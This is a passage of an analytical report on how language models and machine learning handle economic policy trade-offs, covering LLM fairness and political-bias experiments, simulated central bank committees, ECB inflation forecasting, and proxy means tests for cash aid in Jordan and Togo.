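| Rule: a worker picked at random | 0.82 | 34 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5 High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.42 | 44 | 18.0 |

Random assignment scored higher than 15 of the 20 models. The rule that followed past returns reached an efficiency of 122, while no model exceeded 69.

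A combination of the first two rules would have done better than every model in the test on both fairness and efficiency. A town that followed past returns in 45% of the task sequences and picked the least-used worker in the rest would average 0.64 for fairness and 76 for efficiency, although work would still be very unequal within some sequences. The models gave up equality without getting the output they could have had in exchange, so their allocation was poor whatever the mayor's goal was meant to be.

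All the models shared work less equally than random choice would have. One reason seems to be that they relied too much on reputation. At the start, the mayor received each worker's results on standard tests. GPT-5 High's assignments had a correlation of 0.80 with these results, compared with 0.56 for DeepSeek-V3. Some workers with impressive test results kept getting work even though they gave only moderate returns.

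The efficiency figures warrant some caution. A fourth rule, which spread tasks among the six workers with the best returns, was barely more efficient than random choice, and it is hard to see why.

### What the formula decides

The models' ranking also depends on how the researchers combined fairness and efficiency. The table shows where seven of the 20 models rank on the official score, on fairness alone and on efficiency alone.

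| Model | Official score | Fairness alone | Efficiency alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2 | 3 | 1 | 15 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 4 | 15 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Grok-4 | 16 | 2 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19 | 17 | 16 |
| GPT-5 High | 20 | 20 | 19 |

DeepSeek-V3 leads the official ranking only because the formula multiplies the measures of equality and output. A town that prioritised equality could reasonably choose Grok-4, which ranks near the bottom, while one that prioritised output would choose Hunyuan-TurboS.

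The study found that being good at conversation does not make a model good at sharing out work, and this conclusion does not depend on the formula. GPT-5 High and Gemini 2.5 Pro were near the top of a popular chatbot ranking but near the bottom on all three of the study's measures.

### Judging outcomes and producing them

The two experiments need not conflict. In Chupilkin's scenarios, the model judges outcomes that are already stated, while the mayor has to produce outcomes through a long series of assignments based on an incomplete record. A model can therefore disfavour inequality when judging a policy and still create it when making assignments. Versions of GPT-4o took part in both experiments. A rise in national inequality cut GPT-4o's score for a stimulus by 16 points, yet as mayor it produced a Gini coefficient of 0.51.

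Armstrong and Mindermann described this problem, in which someone's behaviour alone is not enough to separate what they want from how well they pursue it. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) assigns priorities to the models in advance, using 23 profiles that put different weights on money, equality and the environment. Some of the profiles favour inequality. The researchers then check whether their method can recover these priorities from a model's choices while treating its errors separately. A ministry using this method would have no assigned profile to compare with the result.

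Small games with money also suggest that fairness can affect the models' choices. In *Outraged AI* (2025), four models, including two from DeepSeek, punished people for unfair divisions more often than human players did. The models' punishment rose sharply when the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14, while people's reactions grew more gradually. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Google's Gemma model accepted any positive offer, but its choices implied a strong aversion to having an unfair advantage.

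In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge their own share of a pirate treasure and compared the answers with those of 150 people. The models applied stricter standards and were much more likely to call a division fair when nobody preferred someone else's share. But unlike people, they almost never accepted a swap that helped another pirate at their own expense.

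### Progressive answers and cautious votes

Barmettler found a similar gap between principles and decisions in Swiss politics. He asked 66 models the policy questions from an online voting guide and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models' answers were left of centre, as in many earlier studies. He then gave leading models the official texts of 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026 and asked them to vote yes or no.

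On the questionnaire, the eight models that answered reliably, all fairly recent and including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte. On the referendums, they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats.

Part of the change may reflect caution. Left-wing parties more often recommended changing the law, so a model that rejects most proposals will appear to move towards the centre-right. Grok 4.20 answered yes to only 3 of the 48 proposals and rejected progressive and conservative ones at nearly the same rate. The number of possible answers also fell from four to two. Barmettler left out the questionnaire's eight budget questions because they did not fit his method, although left and right often differ most on these. His results are therefore better evidence about general political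 leanings than about public spending.

### Leanings about facts

The experiments described so far concern values, but a model's predictions can also favour one political side. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) collected 878 findings from leading economics and finance journals on questions where supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets expect different results. For example, free-market supporters expect a higher minimum wage to reduce hiring, while supporters of intervention expect employment not to fall. The researchers described each setting to 20 models and asked which way the effect went.

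On average, the models were right 70% of the time when the published finding favoured intervention and 60% of the time when it favoured markets. Of the 20 models, 17 were more accurate on findings that favoured intervention. The gap was largest in health care, at 20 percentage points, and almost absent in trade.

Some of this gap may come from the economics literature, since 58% of the published findings were on the interventionist side. A model that guessed the more common answer when in doubt would show the same kind of gap. Lee and colleagues also compared two Qwen models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. In the smaller model, the gap was about 10 percentage points before this training, which then doubled it. This suggests that both the original text and the instruction training contribute, though two models are limited evidence.

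The newest models in the test tended instead to be more accurate when the evidence favoured markets, by 3 points in the case of Claude Opus 4.6. A ministry that knows which way an older model leans should therefore not assume that the model replacing it leans the same way.

A model's mistaken forecasts can matter as much as its values. If a model wrongly predicts that a minimum wage will not raise unemployment, the policy avoids a penalty like the 16 points for unemployment in Chupilkin's experiment. The recommendation would still look to an official like a summary of the evidence.

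### Budgets for Spain and Germany

When a model drafts a budget, the effect of the request's layout can be mistaken for a political preference. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán had four models divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among 72 items in 12 areas. All four gave far less to pensions, and more to housing and employment, than approximate OECD figures for actual spending.

| Area | Actual share | Models' average share | Share of the 72 items |
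|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 40–45% | 15% | 7% |
| Health | 25–30% | 19% | 15% |
| Children and family | 8–10% | 6% | 8% |
| Employment | 5–6% | 11% | 10% |
| Housing | 1–3% | 9% | 10% |

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán think that the models reflect public debate, in which housing and youth unemployment get more attention than pensions. The last column suggests a simpler explanation for part of the result, since pensions made up only 5 of the 72 items and housing 7. A model that divided the money evenly between items would also give housing more. GPT-4o gave pensions 8%, close to an even division, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave them 26% in Spain. The models also had to fund schools and courts from the same total, and following the OECD shares would have left little money for either.

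Even a real difference from current spending would not show that a model was wrong, because most pension spending goes to meet promises that governments made decades ago. A person designing a budget from scratch might well divide it differently. That difference would still be a practical problem for a finance minister, who cannot cut pensions by two thirds.

### Instructions, roles and languages

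Small changes to a request can shift the answers considerably. When Chupilkin's model played a central bank governor deciding on interest rates, high inflation cost a policy 12.9 points, compared with 5 to 6 in the other roles. That seems sensible, because controlling inflation is a central bank's job. But it means that two departments could get different advice about the same forecasts from the same model. (Models that imitate particular rate-setters belong with central banks.)

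Shi and colleagues added sentences to the mayor's instructions. Threatening to dismiss the mayor for unfairness, or promising that fairness would strengthen the mayor's position, raised fairness by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency by 6 or 7 points. Appeals to justice and shared values raised fairness by 0.03 or less. The researchers infer that models respond more to incentives than to moral arguments. However, the threat and the promise both began with the order "You must be fair", which the moral appeals lacked. That order alone may explain the difference.

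They also limited the mayor's explanation to one short sentence. Work then became more unequal in eight of nine models, which the researchers interpret as a stronger preference for efficiency, but efficiency rose in only five. With Hunyuan-TurboS, inequality rose from a Gini coefficient of 0.55 to 0.74, while efficiency fell from 69 to 47. Shorter answers are cheaper and faster, so a government office has a reason to ask for them.

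The language of the question strongly affects some models' answers. Barmettler presented the referendums in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same vote in all four languages on 98% of the proposals, while Mistral Large did so on 50%. Llama 4 Maverick voted yes on 65% of proposals in German and 94% in Italian. These differences did not follow the real voting differences between German-speaking and French-speaking Switzerland. Italian-speaking and German-speaking officials might therefore get different advice for reasons unrelated to what either community wants.

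A model's country of origin seems to matter less. Barmettler found no effect of origin on the questionnaire answers, though he asked the questions only in German. In the Spanish and German budgets, the two most similar models were the American Claude and the Chinese DeepSeek, whose allocations had a correlation of 0.97 or more.

### Attempts to make models neutral

Some developers train their models to decline political questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98% of the referendums when given a short summary in German, but on only 13% when given the whole booklet. Refusals that depend so much on the text supplied are not a reliable safeguard, and they are little help to an official who has to choose a policy.

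In another approach, Lee and colleagues showed models an example before asking the question: one related finding that supported either intervention or markets. This shifted some answers, but not reliably towards the correct ones, and the difference between the two kinds of question remained.

Developers can also retrain a model on human judgements. Han and colleagues retrained two models on the human answers about pirate treasure, but the models learned to give the most common answer rather than reflect the range of opinion. The researchers attribute this to the small amount of human data now available, so larger collections might work better.

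Correcting a model also requires deciding what weights it should have. A model that responded equally to all seven of Chupilkin's forecasts would still give each one a weight, and those weights would still depend on the size of the steps in each forecast. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest training models on actual budgets, but that would teach them to favour whatever governments already do, just as welfare weights inferred from existing tax law reflect the priorities already in that law. A ministry could ask only for forecasts and make the value judgements itself, but this would not remove the leanings that Lee and colleagues found in the forecasts.

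### The same adviser in many governments

Officials in different countries have different leanings, but if many governments and firms consult the same few models, their mistakes may coincide. Suppose 20 finance ministries each rely on an adviser who gets a certain kind of question wrong 30% of the time. If the advisers err independently, more than half of the ministries will be wrong only about 2% of the time. If all 20 use the same model and get the same answer, they will all be wrong together 30% of the time.

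Shared mistakes can also do more damage than separate ones. If one country overdoes a stimulus, the world price of oil may barely change, but if 20 countries do so together, they could raise it for everyone, including countries that never used the model. Banks that relied on the same model's forecast might all stop lending to an industry in the same month.

Buying models from several suppliers may offer less protection than it seems to, which Barmettler calls the "diversity illusion". On his questionnaire, leading models from 19 families showed 92% agreement, compared with 89% among Swiss politicians from the same party. But models with similar opinions do not always produce similar plans, as with GPT-4o and Claude on pensions. Human advisers are not fully independent either, since many economists learned from the same textbooks. The risk from shared models is therefore a matter of degree,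 and nobody has yet measured how often governments follow the models' advice.

People may adopt a model's leaning without noticing it. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán describe experiments by Fisher and colleagues in which people divided a budget among four areas of government before and after talking with a liberal, conservative or neutral model. They moved towards the model's position even when that position went against their own politics. Those who knew more about AI also moved, but less.

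Defenders of such advisers can reply, largely correctly, that a model's leanings are easier to measure than an official's. An official would not answer 640 scenarios 100 times, and would soon realise what the questions were for if they did. With a model, researchers can change a single forecast and keep everything else the same, then publish the resulting weights for anyone to dispute. A ministry could do this before it adopts a model and again after every update.

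However, the measurements would have to match the job the model does. A test in German may reveal little about its advice in Italian, and a questionnaire may not predict how it would vote on a bill. Correcting a leaning is harder still, because examples and retraining have worked poorly so far. With most commercial models, the developer also controls the training, so a ministry can change the instructions it gives the model but not the model itself. If the developer corrects a leaning, the change reaches every government that uses the model. That is an advantage when the correction is right, but it also lets one company's judgement about how to balance jobs, prices and equality influence policy in countries where it is not accountable to voters.

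## Machine learning in central banks

In most rich countries, unelected officials at central banks decide how to balance jobs against prices. They set the interest rate at which banks lend to one another for short periods. A higher rate makes loans more expensive, so households and firms spend less, which slows price rises but also reduces employment. Legislatures deliberately gave central banks this power and told them, more or less clearly, what to use it for. Central banks now prepare some of these decisions with the help of machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data instead of following rules that a person wrote.

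### Inflation against unemployment

Economists usually write a central bank's goal as a loss, a number that the bank should make as small as possible:

L = (π − π*)² + λ(u − u*)²

Here π is inflation and π* is its target. Unemployment is *u*, and *u** is its normal rate, roughly the lowest the economy can sustain without inflation speeding up. The parameter λ (lambda) sets how much the unemployment gap counts compared with the inflation gap.

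Suppose the inflation target is 2%, normal unemployment is 4%, and everyone on the committee accepts the same forecasts.

| Decision | Inflation | Unemployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise rates | 2% | 6% | 4λ |
| Hold rates | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.25 + 0.25λ |

Raising rates gives a smaller loss than holding them if λ is below 0.6, and a larger loss if λ is above 0.6. A member with a λ of 0.5 will therefore vote to raise rates, while one with a λ of 0.7 will vote to hold them.

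They disagree about who should bear the harm. In a country with 10 million workers, raising rates leaves 150,000 more people unemployed than holding them does. Holding rates adds 1.5 points to inflation, so a pensioner with a fixed income of 20,000 euros loses about 300 euros of purchasing power in a year. A family with a fixed-rate mortgage gains if its wages keep up with prices, because its debt does not grow. So λ works like a crude welfare weight. Because the formula contains only national rates, the calculated loss is the same whether the 150,000 are temporary workers in their twenties or managers close to retirement.

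The rest of the formula also affects the result. Squaring makes one large gap count for more than two small ones. If the committee added up the plain gaps, the decision would change at a λ of 1. The normal rate of unemployment matters even more, and nobody can observe it directly. If it is 5% rather than 4%, the decision changes at a λ of 3. A member with a λ of 1 would then switch from holding rates to raising them, even though she values jobs as much as before.

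### What the law says about lambda

The European Central Bank (ECB) and the American Federal Reserve (the Fed) have different mandates. The European Union's treaty makes price stability the ECB's primary objective. The ECB must also support the Union's general economic policies, which include full employment, but only where this does not endanger price stability. *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa, 2025) describes the Fed as having a dual mandate of maximum employment and price stability. Congress did not rank one goal above the other.

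On a strict reading of its mandate, the ECB should raise rates in the example, as if λ were 0. If the Fed's two goals count equally, λ is 1 and it should hold. But neither mandate is that precise. The treaty does not define price stability, and the ECB chose a target of 2% "over the medium term", so it could hold rates if it expected inflation to fall back within two or three years. The Fed also chose its own 2% target and has no fixed number for maximum employment.

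Both mandates are agreements on abstract phrases, like those Sunstein finds in constitutions. Committee members with different values of λ can work under either mandate for years, but a program that minimised the loss would need a specific value of λ from the start.

### What central banks use

People still set interest rates at the ECB and the Fed, but they first read forecasts and text analyses prepared with the help of machine learning.

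The best-documented case is an ECB model that estimates how likely inflation is to turn out higher or lower than the bank's economists expect. *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence*, a post by Arce, Klieber and colleagues on the ECB's blog (21 April 2026), reports that the bank has used the model to help prepare monetary policy since the end of 2022. The model uses 60 indicators of expected inflation, costs, economic activity and financial conditions.

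The model is a quantile regression forest, made up of many decision trees. Each tree sorts past periods into groups using criteria such as whether wages were growing faster than 3%. To make a forecast, the program finds the past periods most often grouped with the present one and uses the inflation that followed them to estimate a range of possible outcomes, with a probability for each. The ECB's other models are mostly linear, so a shock twice as large has twice the effect. Firms may change their prices much faster after a large shock, and a forest can capture this.

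Arce and colleagues compared the model with the bank's official projections for 2025. For the second and fourth quarters, the model's range lay mostly or entirely above the projection, and inflation was 0.2 percentage points higher than projected. The projection was more accurate when it was near the middle of the range. These results are encouraging, but they cover only four quarters, the misses were small, and two of the model's developers helped write the post.

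The model improves less on existing central forecasts. Its developers, Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes, report in *Density forecasts of inflation* (2024) that it was competitive with good linear models and with surveys of forecasters, and that its median forecasts were very close to the ECB's own. They think the ECB's economists were already using judgement to correct their linear models.

Other central banks report similar work. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's Bundesbank, said in a speech that his staff use machine learning to model inflation, interest rates, government spending, loans and trade. He adds in *AI and the future of central banking* (Nagel, 2025) that these methods are "not always superior" to traditional ones and do not replace expert knowledge. The bank also has a language model called MILA, which classifies each sentence of a central bank's statements as hawkish (pointing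 towards higher interest rates) or dovish (pointing towards lower ones), according to *Monetary policy communication according to artificial intelligence* (Bundesbank, 2025). *AI-Based Forecasting of Czech Inflation* (2026), a Czech National Bank working paper, applies the ECB's type of model to a small open economy and reports better results than linear models.

None of these tools contains a λ. On 30 April 2026 the ECB's Governing Council left rates unchanged and said that the risks of higher inflation and weaker growth had both intensified (statement reproduced in TrendMacro's *Data Insights*, 2026). A model can estimate both risks, but the Council had to decide which to worry about more.

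### How values enter a forecast

The choice of price index can still make a forecast favour one group over another. The ECB's target refers to consumer prices as a whole, but Arce and colleagues judged the model on core inflation, which leaves out energy and food. Suppose food and energy prices rise by 10% and all other prices by 2%. Core inflation is then 2%, but a poor household that spends 40% of its budget on food and energy faces inflation of 5.2%, and a rich one that spends 15% faces 3.2%. Central banks have a good reason to watch core inflation, because energy and food prices swing widely and the ECB's interest rates have little effect on the world price of oil. But an official who reads only the core figure will not see that the poor household is struggling.

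The choice of forecast also depends on how much harm errors in each direction do. A forecast that is too low may lead the bank to leave rates too low and let prices run ahead of wages, while one that is too high may lead it to raise rates needlessly and put people out of work. Someone who considers these errors equally bad, with harm proportional to their size, should use the median forecast. Someone who thinks a forecast that is too low does twice as much harm should use the level that inflation has a two-in-three chance of staying below. The range in the ECB's chart runs from the 16th to the 84th percentile. Its upper end would be the right single forecast for someone who thought underestimating inflation was about five times as bad as overestimating it.

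The ECB's model deals rather well with the question of whether overestimates or underestimates are worse, because it shows the whole range of possible outcomes and lets its users decide. If a model reports a single number, its developers have already made that decision, often by training it to minimise squared errors, which treats an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size as equally bad.

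A harder problem is that the training data reflect past policy. For most of the euro's existence, the ECB has resisted inflation above 2%. Suppose inflation usually fell after wages had grown by 5%, because the bank raised rates in response. A model trained on these records may forecast falling inflation whenever wages grow by 5%, although this will happen only if the Council reacts as its predecessors did. A Council that wanted to give jobs more weight would be relying on a forecast based on the old priorities. In its basic form, a quantile regression forest also can't forecast an inflation rate higher than any in its data.

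### Committees of language models

Researchers have also used language models to imitate the Federal Open Market Committee, the twelve voting members who set the Fed's interest rate. *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) describes the most detailed version. Kazinnik and Sinclair gave each of twelve copies of a language model the biography, speeches and known leanings of one member, along with the economic data available before the meeting. The simulated members discuss the economy, with junior members speaking first, and then say which rate they favour. The simulated chair proposes a rate, and the others vote.

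Three other teams used simpler designs. Hou, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FedSight AI*, had three simulated members debate options that a simulated economist had drafted. Takano and colleagues used seven members, ranging from a strong hawk to a strong dove. Helm and Dassori (2026), in *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, imitated 17 real Fed officials, scored how hawkish their answers to a set of questions were, and predicted each decision from the average score.

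| Study | Meetings tested | Decisions right | Score for always predicting no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazinnik and Sinclair | 218 (2000–2026) | 91% | 66% |
| Hou and colleagues | 16 (2023–2024) | 94% | 56% |
| Helm and Dassori | 32 (2022–2025) | 69% | 47% |
| Takano and colleagues | 60 (2000–2025) | 52% | 50% |

The scores are hard to compare because the tests differed in difficulty. Hou and colleagues showed their simulated members the odds that financial markets gave to each outcome, and the rate projections of the real policymakers, which revealed much of the answer. Takano and colleagues made their test harder by including only meetings where the decision differed from the ones before and after. In Helm and Dassori's test, repeating the last decision every time would have scored 78% but missed all seven turning points. Their method caught two of the seven, but it never predicted a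 cut, although the Fed made six.

The language models may also have reproduced answers from their training text. Kazinnik and Sinclair tested for this and found that their model could often recall past decisions when asked directly. But their simulation's average error was about the same before and after the model's training cutoff (0.08 and 0.09 percentage points), and its largest errors were for famous emergency meetings whose results the model could recall. This is fairly good evidence that the simulation did not simply rely on recall. By contrast, for meetings after its model's training cutoff, Helm and Dassori's method did no better than always predicting no change.

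The high scores come from a conditional test, in which the model receives some information it would otherwise have to predict. *Discussion of FOMC in Silico* (Holm-Hadulla, 2026) notes that an earlier version was much less accurate in an unconditional test. Holm-Hadulla, an economist at the ECB, also points out that committees don't only set a rate, but also choose what to say about future policy and whether to buy bonds. When a committee settles several questions together, every option can lose a majority vote to some other option, as in the division of 100 coins.

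Kazinnik and Sinclair then used the simulation to test changes to the committee. In a scenario with high inflation and a weak economy, replacing four of the twelve members with hawks from the Fed's past changed the year-end interest rate by 1.68 percentage points. Changing the chair or the committee's formal mandate had a much smaller effect. The language models had been told which members were hawks, so the experiment partly measures how strongly a model acts out an assigned role. But if real committees behave at all similarly, λ depends more on the choice of members than on the law.

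Discussion produced agreement in the simulated committee but did not make its forecasts more accurate. Dissent was about 40% higher without discussion. In Takano and colleagues' experiment, the share of votes to leave rates unchanged rose from 56% before debate to 70% after.

### Why matching past votes is not enough

All these scores measure agreement with what the Fed did. In February 2022, American consumer prices were almost 8% higher than a year earlier, and the Fed had not yet begun to raise rates. Many economists think it waited too long. Yet a simulated committee that voted to raise rates in the summer of 2021 would have scored lower than one that waited until March 2022, as the Fed did. Past votes, like tax laws, reflect both priorities and mistakes, and a good imitation reproduces both. Imitation can still help investors predict the next decision and researchers understand how committees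 work, but it gives a central bank no reason to follow the simulation's advice.

In *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026) propose to judge a language model by the results of its policy choices. They connected a small model to six simulated economies of the kind that central banks use. At each turn, the model chooses a policy, such as raising interest rates by a certain amount. The simulator calculates the outcome, and the model's reward depends on the weighted sum of squared gaps. When they test the model on real events in the euro area, they plan to measure how well its choices stabilise the simulated economy, and deliberately not whether it agrees with the ECB.

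No results have yet been reported for the trained model, but first checks with hand-picked policies show how much the scoring matters. In a simulated economy with high inflation and weak output, a small rate rise slightly improved the score under weights that favoured low inflation, reducing the loss from 334 to 333. Under standard weights, a larger rise increased the loss from 369 to 378. Because the rises differed in size, the weights may explain only part of the difference in outcomes.

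In a simulated recession, cutting rates worsened the score, raising the loss from 216 to 248. Dubey and colleagues point out that a policy's costs can appear at once while its benefits take several quarters, so a model scored over a short period may learn that doing little is safest. The designers must therefore choose both the weights and the number of months to count. A short period favours people a policy would hurt this year over people it would help next year.

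### Accountability before the decision

Mustacchi (2026), in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, argues that the usual forms of accountability are not enough, even when people make the final decision. A system with no authority to decide still shapes officials' reasoning if it influences which risks they consider. Keeping a person in charge helps only if that person can understand the system's output, question it and reject it. The ECB is independent of governments, and in return it must explain its actions to the public, mainly through the European Parliament. It cannot do this properly if part of its reasoning comes from a system that nobody can reconstruct.

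Mustacchi concludes that accountability should start with the analysis. Where AI has a material role, the bank should be able to show what the system produced, who reviewed it, what limitations they found, whether anyone overrode it, and who took responsibility for using it. She does not ask the bank to publish every model.

This seems right, and it should be feasible for a tool like the ECB's inflation model. A model's influence is hardest to record when the economist ends up agreeing with it. Suppose an economist would have projected inflation of 2.2%, sees that the model's median is 2.4%, and writes 2.4%. The record will show that the two agree, and readers may mistake this for two independent estimates. The bank could avoid this by having its economists write down a projection before they see the model's. Arce and colleagues suggest that such models may reduce the need for expert judgement,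 which could make the problem worse because the bank would also use that judgement to check the models.

A full record of the analysis would still leave out λ. Members of the European Parliament could learn why the inflation forecast rose by 0.2 points, but not why the Council thought the rise mattered more than the jobs at risk. The Council could tell them more by publishing its forecasts for each option. In the first example, anyone could then work out that a decision to hold rates implies a λ above 0.6, and ask the bank's president to defend that value.

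### The case for rules and independent experts

There is a serious argument against letting elected politicians set λ, the weight given to employment relative to inflation. In 1977 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed why a government that can change its policy at any time may do worse than one that has committed to a policy in advance. For example, a government may be tempted to cut interest rates before an election to create jobs. Workers and firms come to expect this and raise wages and prices in advance, so the country ends up with higher inflation and no lasting gain in employment. In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed that voters would be better off with a central banker who cares more about inflation than they do, and who therefore has a lower λ.

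A fixed rule would leave even less to discretion. The best known is one that the economist John Taylor published in 1993:

interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which the economy's output is above or below normal. With inflation at 3.5% and output 2% below normal, the rule gives a rate of 5.25%. Anyone can check this calculation, unlike a committee's judgement or the output of a forest of decision trees. But the weights in the rule are choices too. If the output gap had a weight of 1 instead of 0.5, the rate would be 4.25%.

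The Fed often departs from policy rules such as the Taylor rule. Kazinnik and Sinclair report that at the 74 meetings where the Fed changed its rate, a simple Taylor rule predicted the direction correctly only 66% of the time. Some of these departures were probably wise, since the rule was written in 1993 and doesn't account for events like a pandemic.

Their simulation also offers some support for leaving the decision to a committee. When a president privately demanded a particular rate from the simulated chair, the other members outvoted the chair and the decision did not change. When the president made the demand in public, the members' preferred rates moved about a tenth as far as he had asked. Such demands would not affect a program with a fixed λ, but the people who maintain it would still choose the price index and estimate normal unemployment, and a president could press them.

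Delegating decisions to a central bank is easiest to defend when the legislature has set the goal and left experts to choose only the means. Legislatures have only partly set the goal for inflation and jobs, so central bank committees decide the rest. Replacing a committee with a program would not settle what the legislature left open, and it would remove the people who now have to explain those decisions.

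### Countries without a vote

The loss function counts only domestic inflation and unemployment, so it gives people abroad a weight of zero, even though American interest rates affect them strongly. As Takano and colleagues explain, when the Fed raises rates, investors move money into dollars, and emerging economies often face falling currencies and tighter credit. If the price of a dollar rises from 10 to 12 units of local currency, a company in such a country that owes a million dollars has to find 12 million units instead of 10 million.

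Suppose that in the first example a rate rise also pushes unemployment in another country 2 points above normal, while holding rates leaves it at the normal level. If the squared unemployment gap abroad had a tenth of the weight of the squared inflation gap at home, the λ above which the committee holds rates would fall from 0.6 to about 0.49. A committee with a λ of 0.55 would then hold rates instead of raising them.

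The Fed can reply that Congress gave it a national mandate, that it has no authority to trade American jobs for foreign ones, and that stable prices in the largest economy help everyone. The first two points are legally correct. The third is often true, but it does little to help the company with the dollar debt.

Some countries are affected even more directly. Ecuador and El Salvador use the dollar, and Kosovo and Montenegro use the euro, without a seat on the committee that sets interest rates for the currency. The ECB's forecasting model estimates inflation in the euro area, so a rise in unemployment in Kosovo would not appear in its results, however many indicators its developers added to improve the forecast.

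## Algorithms that choose who receives cash aid

A cash aid programme has to decide about each household, whereas a central bank's loss function contains only national rates. A family the programme turns down may eat less that month. Rich countries usually check an applicant's recent income records. In poorer countries, many people farm for themselves or work informally, so the government has no record of their earnings and has to estimate who is poor.

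The World Bank, the largest lender for social protection, has done much to spread one way of making that estimate. CHRGJ, a human rights centre at New York University, points to the Bank's support for Brazil's Bolsa Família programme since 2003. According to Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023), eight of the Bank's ten borrowers in the Middle East and North Africa have taken loans to build or upgrade systems for selecting poor households. The number of countries with a social registry, a database officials use to decide who qualifies for aid, rose from 23 in 2013 to 60 in 2022.

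### How a proxy means test works

Economists call the usual method a proxy means test. Officials first survey a sample of households in detail. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, used a survey of 6,171 households in Togo, in West Africa, which asked about spending on more than 200 items in interviews of about three hours. Nobody could interview a whole country this way, so analysts look for a few easily checked traits that predict spending. In Togo they chose 12. They then fit a formula to the survey, which might look like this:

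daily spending per person = 1.20 + 0.50 (if the household owns a motorbike) + 0.40 (if it has a cement floor) − 0.10 × (number of children)

Officials collect these traits from every applicant, calculate the scores and pay applicants in order, starting with the lowest score, until the money runs out. A family with a motorbike, an earth floor and four children scores 1.30 dollars. If the money runs out at a score of 1.25 dollars, the family gets nothing.

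Owning a motorbike adds 0.50 to a family's score because families with motorbikes spent more on average in the survey. A family whose harvest has failed may be living on $0.90 a day, but its score stays at 1.30 as long as it keeps the motorbike. The Togolese formula explained about 48% of the variation in household spending (measured in logarithms), a share similar to that of formulas in Indonesia, Peru and Jamaica. A version for rural areas alone explained only 17%, because rural households own similar things.

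### Missing the poor and paying the better-off

A programme's exclusion error is the share of poor households that it fails to pay, and its inclusion error is the share of its payments that go to households that are not poor.

Suppose a district has 1,000 households, 200 of them poor, and money for 200 payments of 100 dollars. If half the payments reach poor households, the other 100 poor households get nothing. The exclusion error (the share of poor households missed) and the inclusion error (the share of payments going to households that aren't poor) are then both 50%. With the same money, the district could instead pay all 1,000 households 20 dollars each.

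| | 200 payments of 100 dollars | 1,000 payments of 20 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Poor households paid | 100 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Money to poor households | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Money to better-off households | 10,000 | 16,000 |

Paying everyone sends an extra 6,000 dollars, or 60 full payments, to better-off households, but it leaves out no poor household. Someone who judges the options only by their mistakes should therefore pay everyone if they think, as most people probably would, that missing one poor household is more than 0.6 times as bad as making one full payment to a better-off one.

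But this way of counting treats a poor household as fully served when it gets 20 dollars. Atkinson's formula takes the size of the payment into account. If poor households live on 100 dollars a month and the others on 300, targeting scores higher when inequality aversion is between zero and about 4. Above 4, paying everyone scores higher, because the formula gives so much weight to the 100 poor households that targeting missed. Someone with an inequality aversion of 4 would accept losing 94 cents of each dollar transferred to a person with half the donor's income. On these figures, a person can care a great deal about poverty and still prefer targeting.

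### Takaful in Jordan

Jordan launched its Takaful programme in 2019, while it was removing fuel subsidies and raising taxes under agreements with the International Monetary Fund. To soften the effect, World Bank loans set aside 200 million dollars for better social assistance. The National Aid Fund, the government agency that runs the programme, first checks whether a household is eligible, for example whether it has a Jordanian head and lives below the official poverty line. The agency then ranks the eligible households using 57 indicators, drawn partly from the records of 37 government agencies, and pays the poorest between 40 and 136 dinars a month (56 to 192 dollars). In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places.

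Human Rights Watch objected to several of the indicators. Higher electricity use counts against a household, but almost three quarters of low- and middle-income households in one survey in Amman lived in badly insulated flats that cost more to heat. Owning a car less than five years old or a business worth at least 3,000 dinars disqualifies a family, and owning an older car lowers its chances. "The car destroyed us," Mariam, who lives in a poor village in the south, told the researchers. She said her family used it to fetch water and sometimes could not afford the diesel.

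Applicants also said the application website rejected them if they listed expenses above their income, so some changed the figures. A man who had lost his job as a pharmacist's assistant entered an income of 300 dinars that he did not have. This could have harmed his chances of receiving aid, because the ranking uses the reported income whenever it is higher than the estimate from the indicators.

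The National Aid Fund replied that applicants could list expenses up to about 20% above their income, and that it had introduced this limit because many people reported high expenses and no income. It said only newer cars and larger businesses automatically disqualified applicants, and that about a quarter of the households it paid owned a car. The World Bank called Takaful one of Jordan's most redistributive and cost-effective anti-poverty programmes, and said 99.7% of the money in its related emergency project went directly to recipients.

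These replies answer part of the criticism. If a quarter of recipients own cars, owning an old car does not by itself disqualify an applicant. The investigation also relied on 70 interviews, 36 of them with Takaful applicants, so it cannot show how common each problem is. Many applicants were guessing why the fund had rejected them, because it would not publish the full list of indicators or their weights, which it described as internal and "constantly changing". Human Rights Watch could not establish whether the ranking used machine learning.

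### Novissi in Togo

Togo had no social registry when the pandemic began. In April 2020 its government launched Novissi, an emergency programme that took applications and paid people by mobile phone. It first paid about 510,000 informal workers in and around the capital, identified by their occupations in the voter register. Women received 12,250 francs a month and men 10,500, a difference that anyone could see and dispute.

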